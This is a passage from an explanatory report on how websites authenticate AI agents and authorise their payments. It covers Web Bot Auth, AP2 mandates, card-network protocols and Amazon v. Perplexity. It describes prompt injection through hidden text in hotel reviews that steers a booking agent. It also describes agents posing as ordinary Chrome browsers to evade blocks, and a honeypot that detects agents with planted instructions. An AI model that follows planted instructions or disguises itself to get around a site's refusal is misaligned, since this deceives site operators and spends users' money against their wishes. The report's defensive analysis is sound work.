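The operator can prepare for a theft by shortening how long sites may keep the directory. A limit of five minutes instead of 24 hours would cut the thief's time accordingly, though sites would have to fetch the directory more often. A site that hears of the theft can also block the address at once, but the protocol includes no way for the operator to notify it.

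If a site cannot fetch the directory, it must keep the keys it has stored rather than treat them as removed, because otherwise one company's outage would make its agents unrecognisable everywhere. An attacker who steals a key and can also take the directory offline might therefore keep the key working for longer.

### Two signatures on one request

Other software often sends an agent's requests. For example, the agent may control a remote browser that runs on another company's servers. The travel site then has to identify both the agent's company and the browser's.

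The draft includes an example in which a user called Alice has an agent that works this way. Applied to the booking, the steps are:

1. The booking agent signs the method, host, path and its own `Signature-Agent` entry.
2. The remote browser adds an entry of its own and signs the same parts. Its signature also covers the agent's three signature headers.
3. The travel site checks each signature separately, with the key from that company's directory.

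The browser's signature has to cover the agent's signature and everything the agent signed, because a signature value does not show which message it belongs to. If the browser signed only the agent's headers, an attacker could move both sets of headers to a different request, and the browser's signature would still pass. If the browser has to change something the agent signed, such as the path, it must not include the agent's signature in what it signs.

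When both checks pass, they show that the remote browser forwarded a request carrying the booking agent's signature, but not that the booking company authorised the browser to act for it. The actor claims in a session token are meant to express that relationship, whereas Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to a later document.

Cloudflare has a simpler, experimental feature for platforms that run automations for many customers. The platform names the operator in the standard `Forwarded` header, much as proxies pass on a visitor's IP address. A site that allows a particular operator could then recognise it on any platform that Cloudflare trusts. Because the platform supplies the name, this is only as reliable as Cloudflare's choice of which platforms to trust.

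### Exchanging a signature for a session

As with DPoP, a site can save computing by verifying a single signature and then issuing a session credential, but a thief could use that credential. To limit the damage, Meunier and Major say the credential should not outlive the signature or have a wider scope than the signature covered. In the booking, a credential based on a one-minute signature would last at most a minute, so the agent would need 12 for the whole visit, still far fewer than 180.

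Because of the limit on scope, a signature over the exact payment request can support only a credential for that request, which is pointless. To open a session for the whole site, the agent has to sign just the host name, which is the least protective option. The travel site could accept a host-only signature to open a session for searching, and require a separate signature over the full request for each reservation and payment.

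### Who signs and who verifies

OpenAI signs the requests of ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser, which acts for users on websites. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the requests list chatgpt.com as their sender, and Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which protect or host websites, check the signatures automatically. Sites on Vercel need no further settings to admit the browser, and customers of the other three can set a rule to allow it. Any other site can fetch OpenAI's key and check the signatures itself, as SeatGeek did with ChatGPT's agent.

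OpenAI also encourages HUMAN's customers to let verified traffic through at sign-in and checkout. For a site that does so, the signature is good evidence that the visitor is OpenAI's browser. Before using it as evidence of a purchase amount, the site should check `Signature-Input` to see whether the signature covers the request body.

Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* explains that only some of Google-Agent's requests are signed, under the identity agent.bot.goog. A site that rejected every unsigned request bearing the name Google-Agent would turn away genuine ones. Google's *Changelog* dates the introduction of Google-Agent to 20 March 2026 and the signing instructions to 4 May. Smaller operators also sign requests. For example, a link scanner from the security company Check Point has its own key directory in Cloudflare's listings.

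A bot operator has to submit its key directory to Cloudflare through a form and pass verification before Cloudflare will treat its signed requests as verified, even though a site and an agent in principle need no prior relationship. The booking company could therefore follow the draft exactly and still go unrecognized by every site that relies on Cloudflare's list.

Operators also face conflicting versions of the format. The September draft requires them to label the address in `Signature-Agent`, as in `sig1="https://booking-agent.example"`. According to Cloudflare's guide, last updated on 27 August, its checker rejects this form and accepts only the plain address used in earlier drafts, so both signed texts above would fail there. OpenAI's instructions still show the plain address. Until Cloudflare changes its checker, an operator that wants to reach sites behind Cloudflare has to send the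 old form. The September draft forbids this, although it allows sites to accept the old form.

### The state of the standard

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. IETF's *WG Action* (2025) announced the formation of a working group on 23 October 2025 and set April 2026 as the date for sending the authentication standard to the body that approves IETF standards. The group missed that date. It adopted Meunier and Major's text as its working document on 1 September 2026, and that version expires on 5 March 2027 unless a new one replaces it.

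Part of the delay came from disagreement about the aim. At the meeting in November 2025, three participants objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem and its use cases first, and the chairs postponed the detailed proposals. Brian Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a method that would take less work. TLS encrypts secure web connections, and in mutual TLS the client also proves its identity, once per connection instead of once per request. However, many sites sit behind a proxy that ends the encrypted connection, so the proof would not reach the site. Meunier and Major chose to sign the HTTP message because the signature travels through the proxy to the site. Another participant, Kevin O'Connor, expected the whole effort to have a negative effect on the web.

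The group's charter, published on IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, excludes end-user authentication, reputation scores for bots and a vocabulary for stating a bot's purpose. It also excludes interfaces meant only for software, so the finished standard is intended for the travel site's ordinary web pages. An agent that books through the site's MCP interface would have to rely on OAuth.

Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a rival system that lets a site admit bots and limit their traffic without linking a request to a particular sender. The agenda for the group's July 2026 meeting gave this proposal and the signature draft 40 minutes each. Anonymous authentication would suit an agent that compares prices at 30 hotels, because each site mainly wants to avoid overload and the traveller would prefer not to be tracked. It would not work for a reservation,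 because the hotel needs to know whom to contact if the guest does not arrive.

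## Authorising each transaction

A fully signed payment request shows that the booking company's software sent it, but not that the traveller agreed to spend 240 euros. A transaction-level record identifies the agent that acted, the person it acted for and exactly what that person approved. European banks had to produce part of such a record before AI agents began making purchases.

### Amount and payee in EU payment law

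*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (European Commission, 2018) requires payment companies to tie a customer's approval of an online payment to that one payment, because remote payments carry a higher risk of fraud. The regulation calls this dynamic linking. Under its chapter on *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the payer must see the amount and the payee. Approving the payment, for example with a fingerprint in the bank's app, then generates an authentication code specific to that amount and payee. The payment company may accept the code only if neither has changed.

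One code can also cover a batch of payments if it is specific to the total and to the payees. According to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a batch may contain thousands of account numbers, which makes linking a code to it much harder to implement than linking a code to a single payment.

Dynamic linking falls short for agents because the code does not cover the goods. If the travel site sells the traveller an 80-euro train ticket and a 160-euro hotel room and collects the money itself, the code covers only a payment of 240 euros to the travel site. The code is still valid if the agent books the wrong night at the same price. It also does not show that an agent filled the basket, and the payer has to be present to see the amount.

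### Signed mandates in Google's protocol

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill these gaps. Its central device is the mandate, a signed statement of what a user has authorised an agent to do. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, each purchase needs two:

- The checkout mandate covers the goods. The agent gives it to the merchant, here the travel site.
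- The payment mandate covers the money. The agent gives it to the credential provider, which is the wallet or other service that holds the traveller's card. The card network and the merchant's payment processor may check it too.

The merchant first signs a checkout listing the items and prices. Both mandates contain a hash of that document, so neither works for a different basket. The wallet receives only the hash, which hides the hotel's name from it. The merchant must use a signature method with a random element, because with one that always gives the same result, such as Ed25519, the wallet could guess the basket, compute the hash and see whether it matched.

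AP2 allows either the traveller or the agent's provider to sign for a booking. A traveller who signs uses a key bound to a credential from an issuer that the merchant trusts, such as a bank. A provider signs with its own key after its app has obtained the traveller's consent. Having the provider sign is simpler but proves less. If the traveller later denies having approved the booking, the signature shows only that the provider, which is not a neutral party, vouched for the approval.

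Whichever key signs, the traveller must give approval on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software without a language model. AP2 leaves identifying the agent to other protocols, so a site that wants to know whose software is making a request still needs the request to be signed.

#### The 240 euros with the traveller present

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, calls this the direct mode. In the booking, it works as follows:

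1. The agent fills the basket. The travel site returns a signed checkout with the ticket, the room and the total of 240 euros.
2. The agent chooses a card from the wallet, drafts both mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The traveller sees the items, the amount and the payee, and approves with a fingerprint. The trusted surface signs both mandates.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
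5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the travel site. The site checks that the hash matches its latest version of the checkout, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. It signs a receipt for the payment, and the site signs one for the order.

The payment mandate contains roughly this:

```
{
  "vct": "mandate.payment.1",
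  "transaction_id": "NivW...gX8",
  "payee": { "id": "travel-site", "name": "Travel Example" },
  "payment_amount": { "amount": 24000, "currency": "EUR" },
  "payment_instrument": { "id": "card-1", "type": "card" }
}
```

The amount is in cents, and `transaction_id` is the hash of the signed checkout. If the site raises the room price after the traveller approves, the new checkout has a different hash, so the old mandate fails.

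#### The same payment approved in advance

Now suppose the traveller has a meeting at 14:05 and can't wait for the agent to finish. At 14:00 they approve a set of limits instead of a basket: one ticket on either of two trains, one room at any of three hotels, this travel site only, no more than 250 euros, before 16:00. AP2 calls the result an open mandate. The payment half looks like this:

```
{
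  "vct": "mandate.payment.open.1",
  "constraints": [
    { "type": "payment.amount_range",
      "currency": "EUR", "max": 25000 },
    { "type": "payment.allowed_payees",
      "allowed": [ { "id": "travel-site",
                     "name": "Travel Example" } ] },
    { "type": "payment.reference",
      "conditional_transaction_id": "Qm4x...8Lk" }
  ],
  "cnf": { "jwk": (the agent's public key) },
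  "exp": 1796486400
}
```

The `reference` constraint ties the payment limits to the matching checkout limits, which list the trains and hotels. The `cnf` field contains the agent's public key, which protects against misuse of a copied mandate, much as DPoP does for a copied token.

At 14:11 the agent has a signed checkout for 240 euros. It writes closed mandates for that checkout, signs them with its own key, and sends them with the open ones. The wallet checks the traveller's signature on the limits, the agent's signature on the purchase, and whether paying this payee 240 euros is within the limits. The travel site checks that the basket contains exactly one permitted ticket and one permitted room. The site receives only the checkout mandates, so it doesn't learn that the traveller would have paid 250 euros, unless it also processes its own payments.

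If the traveller had set the limit at 200 euros, the wallet would return an error instead of a payment token. The booking company could then ask the traveller to approve the 240-euro payment directly. A request signature alone could not enforce the limit.

#### Status

Google gave AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, and PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the announcement to 28 April 2026. The protocol works as an extension to the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which handles the wider purchase. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* specifies where the mandates go in a merchant's checkout and requires the agent platform's signature to cover the merchant's signature. AP2's documentation still offers sample agents that work with mock payment companies, and describes fully delegated purchases as a near-future feature.

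### Visa, Mastercard and the Agentic Commerce Protocol

The card networks started from a different problem, helping merchants tell approved shopping agents from other bots. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* use request signing to do this. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, merchants or the content delivery networks in front of their sites check the signatures against Visa's registry of approved agents.

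Visa says the signed request also contains the agent's declared intent to look at or buy a specific product, and data that help the merchant recognise the customer. A valid signature proves that the agent made this declaration, but not that the traveller did. The traveller approves the payment separately through Visa's payment passkeys, which link each payment to a verified cardholder and support compliance with the EU's authentication rules, according to Retail Systems' *Visa takes agentic commerce live with European banks and merchants*.

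Visa's scheme is in live use on a small scale. More than 30 European card issuers have completed purchases made by agents, and the merchants include the travel site lastminute.com. The site's chief executive, quoted by Visa, called it a pilot and said "early days". An issuer can be counted after a single purchase, so the number of issuers is a poor guide to how many purchases agents have made.

Mastercard Agent Pay admits only registered agents, which pay with network tokens that replace the card number. Birch (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm an Agent*, welcomes such registration but points out that it shows a merchant only that a network has registered the agent. It does not provide portable, legally recognised proof of who the principal is and what they authorised.

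Mastercard introduced the Verifiable Intent framework with Google. The FIDO Alliance describes it as a single tamper-resistant record of the consumer's verified identity, the instructions they gave the agent and the resulting transaction. The consumer has to complete a biometric step before the agent can buy. A merchant could then compare the purchase with the instructions, as it can when a consumer approves a purchase in advance under AP2.

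Mastercard's *Europe is building the foundations for trusted agentic commerce* states that all Mastercard issuers in Europe can now accept Agent Pay at the network level, and that banks have completed controlled live purchases with passkeys. Those purchases took place on Priceless.com, which Mastercard runs, so they are a better test of the payment path than of an independent merchant's checks. Verifiable Intent, the other part of the programme, is still a draft (version 0.1), according to Mastercard's project page, *Verifiable Intent (VI)*. Mastercard has published the specification and a sample implementation, and its *Verifiable Intent* mentions developer tools for using the specification with Agent Pay.

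The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) relies least on signed statements from the buyer. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes a protocol created by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta, whose components include a checkout that agents can operate and a way to pass payment tokens safely between the parties. Stripe's version of the token, the Shared Payment Token, works for one seller, up to a set amount and for a limited time. Stripe would tell the travel site that the token was valid for up to 240 euros. The token contains no statement signed by the traveller about the room or the train, so evidence of what they approved would have to come from the agent platform's records.

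ACP launched with Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT feature that was the protocol's best-known use. OpenAI retired the feature in March 2026, after only about a dozen Shopify merchants had connected to it, according to *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*, a guide by the payments vendor Eco. The protocol itself continues, and its latest stable version dates from 17 April 2026.

A merchant who wants to accept all of these agents would have to support several formats. A FIDO Alliance payments group, chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa, is working from both AP2 and Verifiable Intent. McConvey (2026) reports in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* that the three companies are also trying to make their protocols work together. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) describes another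 open standard, whose backers include Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Stripe backs two of these efforts, which suggests that even the companies involved don't expect one protocol to dominate soon.

### What a mandate catches

The most serious threat to an agent's purchase is text that misleads the agent. A hotel review might contain a hidden instruction to book a particular room, and the agent may follow it, using its own valid keys and a genuine approval. AP2 assumes that preventing such attacks is infeasible and treats every language model as a potential attacker. Its mandates are therefore meant to limit the damage, and how well they do so depends on whether the traveller approved the final basket or only the limits on the purchase.

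| What goes wrong | Traveller approved the final basket | Traveller approved limits in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The basket changes after approval | Caught, because the hash no longer matches | Caught if the new basket breaks a limit |
| The agent buys from a site the traveller did not choose | The traveller can see it | Caught, if the limits name the permitted sites |
| The agent picks the worst of the permitted hotels | The traveller can see it | Not caught |
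| The agent drafts limits that are too wide | Does not arise | Caught only if the traveller notices |
| The agent uses one approval for two purchases | Caught, because the approval fits one checkout | Depends on the agent's software and the wallet |
| The site describes the room falsely | Not caught | Not caught |

When the traveller approves the final basket, the software check is strong, but the traveller is the weak point. A misled agent can present a bad choice, and a traveller who approves by reflex will sign it. The merchant's signature does not prevent this, because it proves only which room the site offered and at what price, and a dishonest site can sign a false description.

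#### Limits that are too wide

With advance approval, the agent can do anything within the limits. If the hidden text makes it choose the most expensive of the three hotels and the total comes to 249 euros, every check passes. AP2's documentation correctly states that the limits strictly bound the worst case, but how much protection this gives depends on how well someone set those limits.

In AP2, the agent works out what the user wants and then drafts those limits. An agent that has read a malicious page could propose a maximum of 2,500 euros instead of 250. The trusted surface would display the figure accurately but could not detect the error. The booking company could reduce this risk by having ordinary software set the maximum from a number the traveller typed, so that the model never handles the number.

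The protocol also requires few limits. The list of constraints is optional, and a short expiry time is only recommended. An open payment mandate with no amount range is still well formed, so a careful wallet should refuse it or go back to the traveller.

Some useful limits have no standard form. AP2 defines two constraints on the basket, which limit the permitted merchants and items. Neither covers the date of the stay or the cancellation terms, unless the site gives each combination its own item number. A traveller who wants a refundable stay on Friday night can check both conditions at the final checkout but can't readily write them into an advance approval. Companies may define new constraints, but a verifier must treat any constraint it does not recognise as failed. This makes it safe to add a new constraint, but the traveller can't use it to book until the travel site supports it.

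Developers also have to check the units of each spending limit. AP2 defines the maximum in an amount range as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives 100.50. The separate budget constraint, which caps total spending, has an example of 1,000.00 dollars and doesn't mention cents. If the agent's software writes 25,000, meaning cents, into a field that the wallet reads as euros, the traveller has approved a hundred times the intended sum.

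#### Approvals that last

A limit on each payment doesn't stop the agent from paying twice. Two 240-euro checkouts would each fall under the 250-euro limit but cost 480 euros together. AP2 forbids the agent to reuse an open mandate until it has received a receipt rejecting the first attempt. Compliance depends on the agent, which the threat model treats as untrusted. The documentation therefore suggests keeping the agent's key in ordinary code that checks each purchase before signing. Wallets and networks may also reject overlapping purchases, but they aren't required to. A wallet is well placed to do so because it has to issue a payment token for each purchase.

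Standing permissions need a running total of spending. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a consumer who lets an agent spend 300 dollars a month on groceries. A 70-dollar purchase complies, and the next two may as well, but a fourth could break the limit. The card credential would still be valid, and the merchant would have done nothing wrong. The merchant cannot detect the breach from its own records, especially if the earlier purchases took place elsewhere.

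EMVCo, the technical body owned by six card networks, has proposed shared "Intent Services" that payment companies could use to register what a consumer authorised, look it up, and update it during and after a transaction. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) notes that merchants, issuers and networks do not routinely exchange this information today. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* reports that EMVCo released the draft on 1 September 2026 and that it creates no requirements yet. EMVCo may later add a standard signal that an agent took part in a payment and a way to identify the agent.

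Many consumers may not want to delegate payment. PYMNTS found that 56% would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments. That favours asking consumers to approve the final basket by default, while allowing those who choose to set limits in advance.

#### Gaps in the record

If the traveller disputes the booking, AP2's records can in principle give an adjudicator evidence of what the traveller and each company saw. The adjudicator recomputes the hash of the signed checkout, confirms that both mandates contain it, and matches each receipt to its mandate.

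Assembling it is harder, because the protocol divides the pieces among the parties for privacy. The travel site has the checkout mandate, while the wallet and the payment processor have the payment mandate. The bank can see that the traveller approved 240 euros but needs the site's copy to find out for which night. AP2 leaves the rules for keeping and retrieving records outside its scope, and only suggests that an automatic way to fetch the checkout mandate would be useful.

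With advance approval, the agent also reveals only the limits a verifier needs. If the traveller permitted three hotels, the site may receive only the name of the one the agent booked. The booking company then holds the complete approval, and it may be a party to the dispute. Travellers should get their own copy when they approve.

Some evidence never enters the record. The traveller may have typed "somewhere quiet near the station", which the agent turned into three hotels. AP2's mandates record the hotels but not the request, so they cannot show whether the agent misunderstood it. Verifiable Intent is meant to include the instructions, which would help if the record keeps the traveller's own words and not just the agent's summary. Even a complete record does not determine who bears the loss. Under AP2, the payment networks decide that, with the mandates as evidence.

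### Posts, contracts and deletions

Mandates could also authorise actions that don't involve money. AP2's documentation describes a general model in which a site asks an agent for proof of authority, the agent presents a mandate, and the site returns a signed receipt. The documentation invites others to define new types of mandate, but supplies only the two for purchases.

The mode in which a person approves the final result transfers fairly easily to actions other than purchases. For a post, the mandate would contain the account and a hash of the text, so the agent could not change the text after approval. For a contract, it would contain the other party's identity and a hash of the document. For a deletion, the site would first have to sign a preview, such as a list of the 4,000 emails to be deleted, which would serve the same purpose as the signed checkout.

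Approval in advance works less well for posts and contracts, because software can check whether 240 is within a limit of 250 but not whether a post is fair or a contract clause is reasonable. It can check only cruder limits, such as which account an agent uses, how many posts it makes a day, which parties it deals with and which folder it uses. These limits would stop an agent from posting 500 times in a day but not from publishing a libellous post.

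A larger gap is that usually nobody is able to require a mandate. In a payment, the wallet releases a payment token only after checking the mandate, so the money cannot move without one. On a social platform, the agent's session token already lets it post, so a mandate for the post has an effect only if the platform demands one. The platforms' rules on automated accounts concern labels and consent to automation, not proof for each post. The booking company could add the check to its own software, but then it would be checking its own agent.

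Contracts have the best legal footing. Birch points to the EU's eIDAS regulation, which provides a common framework for electronic signatures, seals and time stamps. A traveller could sign a final contract under those rules whether or not an agent negotiated it. There is no standard way yet to grant an agent limited authority to sign later, but the digital identity wallets that the EU is introducing could become the basis for one. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and the WE BUILD project see these wallets as a foundation of trust for agents. The FIDO Alliance also has a working group on how people delegate actions to agents in general, chaired by members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

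The message asking the hotel clerk to hold the room until midnight is the hardest part of the booking to authorise, because it has no checkout, no total and no software at the hotel's end to verify a mandate. The agent can show the traveller the exact message before sending it and keep a signed copy of the approval, but the clerk would still have to trust the agent or ring the traveller.

Deletions need the most caution because a receipt cannot restore a deleted archive, whereas a bank can refund a payment. Until a standard exists, a site can add its own safeguards. It can show the account holder the exact list of items to be deleted on its own page, ask for confirmation on a separate device that the agent does not control, store the approval with a hash of the list, and delay the deletion for a few days.

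## Handling agents that do not identify themselves

Labels, tokens, signatures and mandates depend on an operator that wants sites to recognise its agent. Some operators do not want this, and others have never set up any of these methods. Nobody knows how large this group is, because a well-disguised agent looks like a person in the logs a researcher would use to count it.

### How often agents announce themselves

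*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 prominent agents using public documentation and correspondence with the developers. It found no documented practice of disclosing by default that the agent is an AI for 21 of them. Seven had both a stable user-agent string and IP ranges that were published, so a site can check whether a visitor using an agent's name is that agent. Six openly used browser-like strings and home or local network addresses, so their traffic resembles a person's.

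These counts cover products, so they do not show the share of visits in which agents do not identify themselves. An agent without a written policy may still identify itself, and one popular agent can produce more traffic than the other 29 combined.

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives*, used server logs to track bots on their own university's websites for 40 days while they varied the rules in robots.txt. The 130 bots that gave a name complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely fetched the file at all. The logs also recorded bots that gave no name, but researchers cannot trace those to an operator. The study therefore mostly covers bots that identify themselves, and the rest probably comply less.

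Another method is to plant instructions in a server's replies and watch how the visitor responds. A language model tends to follow them, while a simple script ignores them and a human intruder answers more slowly. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research used this method on a deliberately vulnerable server. Over three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts, of which eight looked like AI agents. That count is nearly two years old and covers only attackers, so it is weak evidence about shopping or booking agents today. The method also becomes less effective as developers train models to ignore planted instructions.

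#### Cloudflare's test of Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare, which protects a large share of the world's websites, published a test of the AI search company Perplexity. Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had indexed and barred all bots through robots.txt. When asked about the domains, Perplexity still gave detailed answers about their pages. According to Cloudflare's post, *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, a crawler with an ordinary Chrome user-agent string fetched pages when the declared crawler was blocked. Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's declared agents sent 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network and the undeclared crawler 3 to 6 million, which would make 11% to 23% of Perplexity's traffic undeclared. In the same test, ChatGPT's agent read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

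Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots?* that fetching a page because a user has just asked a question is not crawling. It also said that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that rents out automated browsers. Perplexity said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through BrowserBase. That would be at most 1.5% of Cloudflare's lower estimate.

The test on the new domains is the better evidence. Hardly anyone else had a reason to visit those pages, so software working for Perplexity almost certainly read them, whoever owned the browser. The test does not show how often this happens on ordinary sites. The estimate of 3 to 6 million depends on how Cloudflare sorted requests that did not reliably identify their sender, and Perplexity disputes that sorting. Even with its broad view of web traffic, Cloudflare could not attribute unsigned requests in a way Perplexity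 accepted.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American case on whether an AI agent must identify itself to a site when it acts in a customer's account concerns Perplexity's browser, Comet. No court has yet ruled that agents must do so. A federal appeals court has held only that the company behind such an agent probably does not break the hacking laws when the agent runs in the customer's own browser.

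Perplexity's Comet browser works like Chrome, with an optional agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that Perplexity's AI products were not welcome in its store. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon says it first detected Comet there in August 2025 and that Perplexity then released new versions to avoid detection. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon's first successful block.

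Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, alleging that its Comet browser posed as Google Chrome while shopping in private customer accounts. PPC Land described the suit as Amazon's first against an AI company over shopping agents. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and its Californian counterpart, both anti-hacking laws. Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco called the case close but granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The order barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's protected systems and, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, told it to destroy the data it had obtained that way. The order never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, suspended it on 16 March, a day before it was due to start (Digital Commerce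 360, 2026).

#### Why the appeals court lifted the ban

A three-judge panel vacated the injunction in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* on 4 August 2026. The CFAA punishes whoever "intentionally accesses" a computer without authorisation, so the panel had to decide who accessed Amazon's computers. Smith (2026), writing for the panel, reasoned that the Assistant did not, because it is a tool and the statute applies to persons. The panel found that Perplexity did not either, because to access a computer means to enter it, and Perplexity's servers receive screenshots from the user's machine and send instructions back without contacting Amazon's servers. It concluded that the user enters Amazon's store with the Assistant's help.

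Neither side had a precedent that fitted the case. In 2016 the same court held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, but the court assumed without discussion that Power Ventures accessed Facebook's computers. In a 2022 case a district court cleared a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook sent to its users, whereas the Assistant itself clicks through the shop. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, a shopper who switched on the Assistant might have been aiding a federal crime.

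Amazon's evidence of harm did not persuade the panel either. The company argued that the Assistant might miss the best price or delivery option, which would damage customers' goodwill. Smith considered this harm abstract because shoppers had chosen the Assistant and might not blame Amazon for its mistakes. The panel also called Amazon's evidence of security risks limited. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks and that Perplexity had since dealt with any that existed.

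Groups on both sides of the wider dispute filed briefs. The panel took its technical description from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and others joined. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws. Trade bodies for retailers, news publishers and airlines also filed briefs.

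#### What remains open

The opinion on Perplexity's shopping agent concerns a preliminary order, two statutes and one product, and Smith expressly left open tort claims and cases in which a company controls its agent more closely. It is narrower than the summary in Rijo (2026), *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, which described the result as agent traffic that no statute lets retailers bar. The dispute centred on the user-agent string, but the panel did not rule on whether Perplexity should have sent one that revealed the Assistant. A federal law like the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, which would ban disguising a bot as a human in connection with a generative AI service, would raise that question directly.

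After this ruling, it matters where an agent runs. If the traveller's booking agent works inside the browser on their own laptop, its operator can cite the ruling. If it works in a remote browser, the operator's own machines contact the travel site, so the panel's main reason for clearing Perplexity does not apply.

In August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, so the August ruling stands (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case returned to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new complaint relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers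 contradicted. The panel's reasoning depended on which servers communicate with which, so proof that it was misinformed could reopen the hacking claim.

That weekend Amazon had also begun blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Amazon says that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta has said that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods. Shoppers who sent Muse to the store got a popup message that an unauthorised agent was breaching the Conditions of Use. Amazon could not have used robots.txt instead because Muse had no user-agent name for the file to list, as Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*.

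The panel noted that Amazon remains free to regulate access through its terms of service. Those terms are awkward to enforce, though, because only the customer has plainly agreed to them. Amazon can close the account of a shopper who uses an agent, but it then loses a customer. To win against the agent's maker, it has to show that the maker was itself bound by the terms or wrongfully led customers to break them.

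#### Honesty and obedience

Amazon's spokesperson asked shopping agents to operate openly and to respect a store's decision not to take part. In *Bullying Is Not Innovation*, its public response to the lawsuit, Perplexity argued that an assistant works for the user and should have the user's permissions.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent could identify itself and still claim the right to enter. In practice, though, a store can easily block an agent that identifies itself. According to Smith, the missing user-agent string would have let Amazon block the Assistant. An operator that expects its agent to be banned if identified has a commercial reason not to identify it, and that reason grows stronger each time a competitor's unidentified agent gets in. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025, so it is judging rivals. A duty to identify agents would probably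 meet less resistance if it also limited the grounds for refusal, for example by letting a store exclude an agent for its conduct but not merely for being an agent. Retailers would object that they may normally choose their business partners, and no court has yet weighed these claims against each other.

### What a missing signature shows

Most visitors to a site that checks for Web Bot Auth signatures will not have one. According to Meunier and Major, a site can conclude nothing from a missing signature, because the sender may be a person or a program and may or may not be hiding. Their draft does not require sites to treat unsigned requests differently or give them grounds to do so.

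Suppose a travel site gets 10,000 visits, 9,000 from people and 1,000 from agents, and 200 of the agents sign their requests. Before checking signatures, the site would put the chance that a given visitor is an agent at 10%. Of the 9,800 unsigned visits, 800 come from agents, so a missing signature lowers that chance slightly, to 8.2%. If 900 of the agents signed, the chance for an unsigned visit would fall to 1.1%. Wider use of signatures therefore reduces the share of agents in unsigned traffic, although the agents that remain would increasingly be those that chose to hide.

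If a booking company states publicly that its agents sign every request, an unsigned request using its name is probably from an impostor. But one that claims to be Google-Agent could be genuine, because Google signs only some of that agent's requests.

A site also learns nothing about the sender when it cannot check a signature, for instance because the operator's key directory is offline.

### Allow, limit, challenge or refuse

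| Response to an unsigned visitor | What it stops | Who else it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Nothing | Nobody, until the volume becomes a burden |
| Limit the rate or the value of actions | Bulk copying, large frauds | Heavy human users, people who share a network address |
| Challenge | Software that cannot answer | People with disabilities or old devices, and anyone in a hurry |
| Refuse | Every visitor the site takes for an agent | People whom the site misjudges |

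A site can limit visitors' activity without knowing what they are. The booking agent sends 15 requests a minute. If the site allowed ten, the booking would take 18 minutes instead of 12, which the traveller would hardly mind. The limit would be a greater obstacle to a firm copying 100,000 pages, but the firm could get around it by fetching 100 pages from each of 1,000 addresses. Limits on value are harder to avoid by splitting up the work. A travel site that asks new visitors for a deposit protects its hotels against no-shows, whether or not the guest used an agent.

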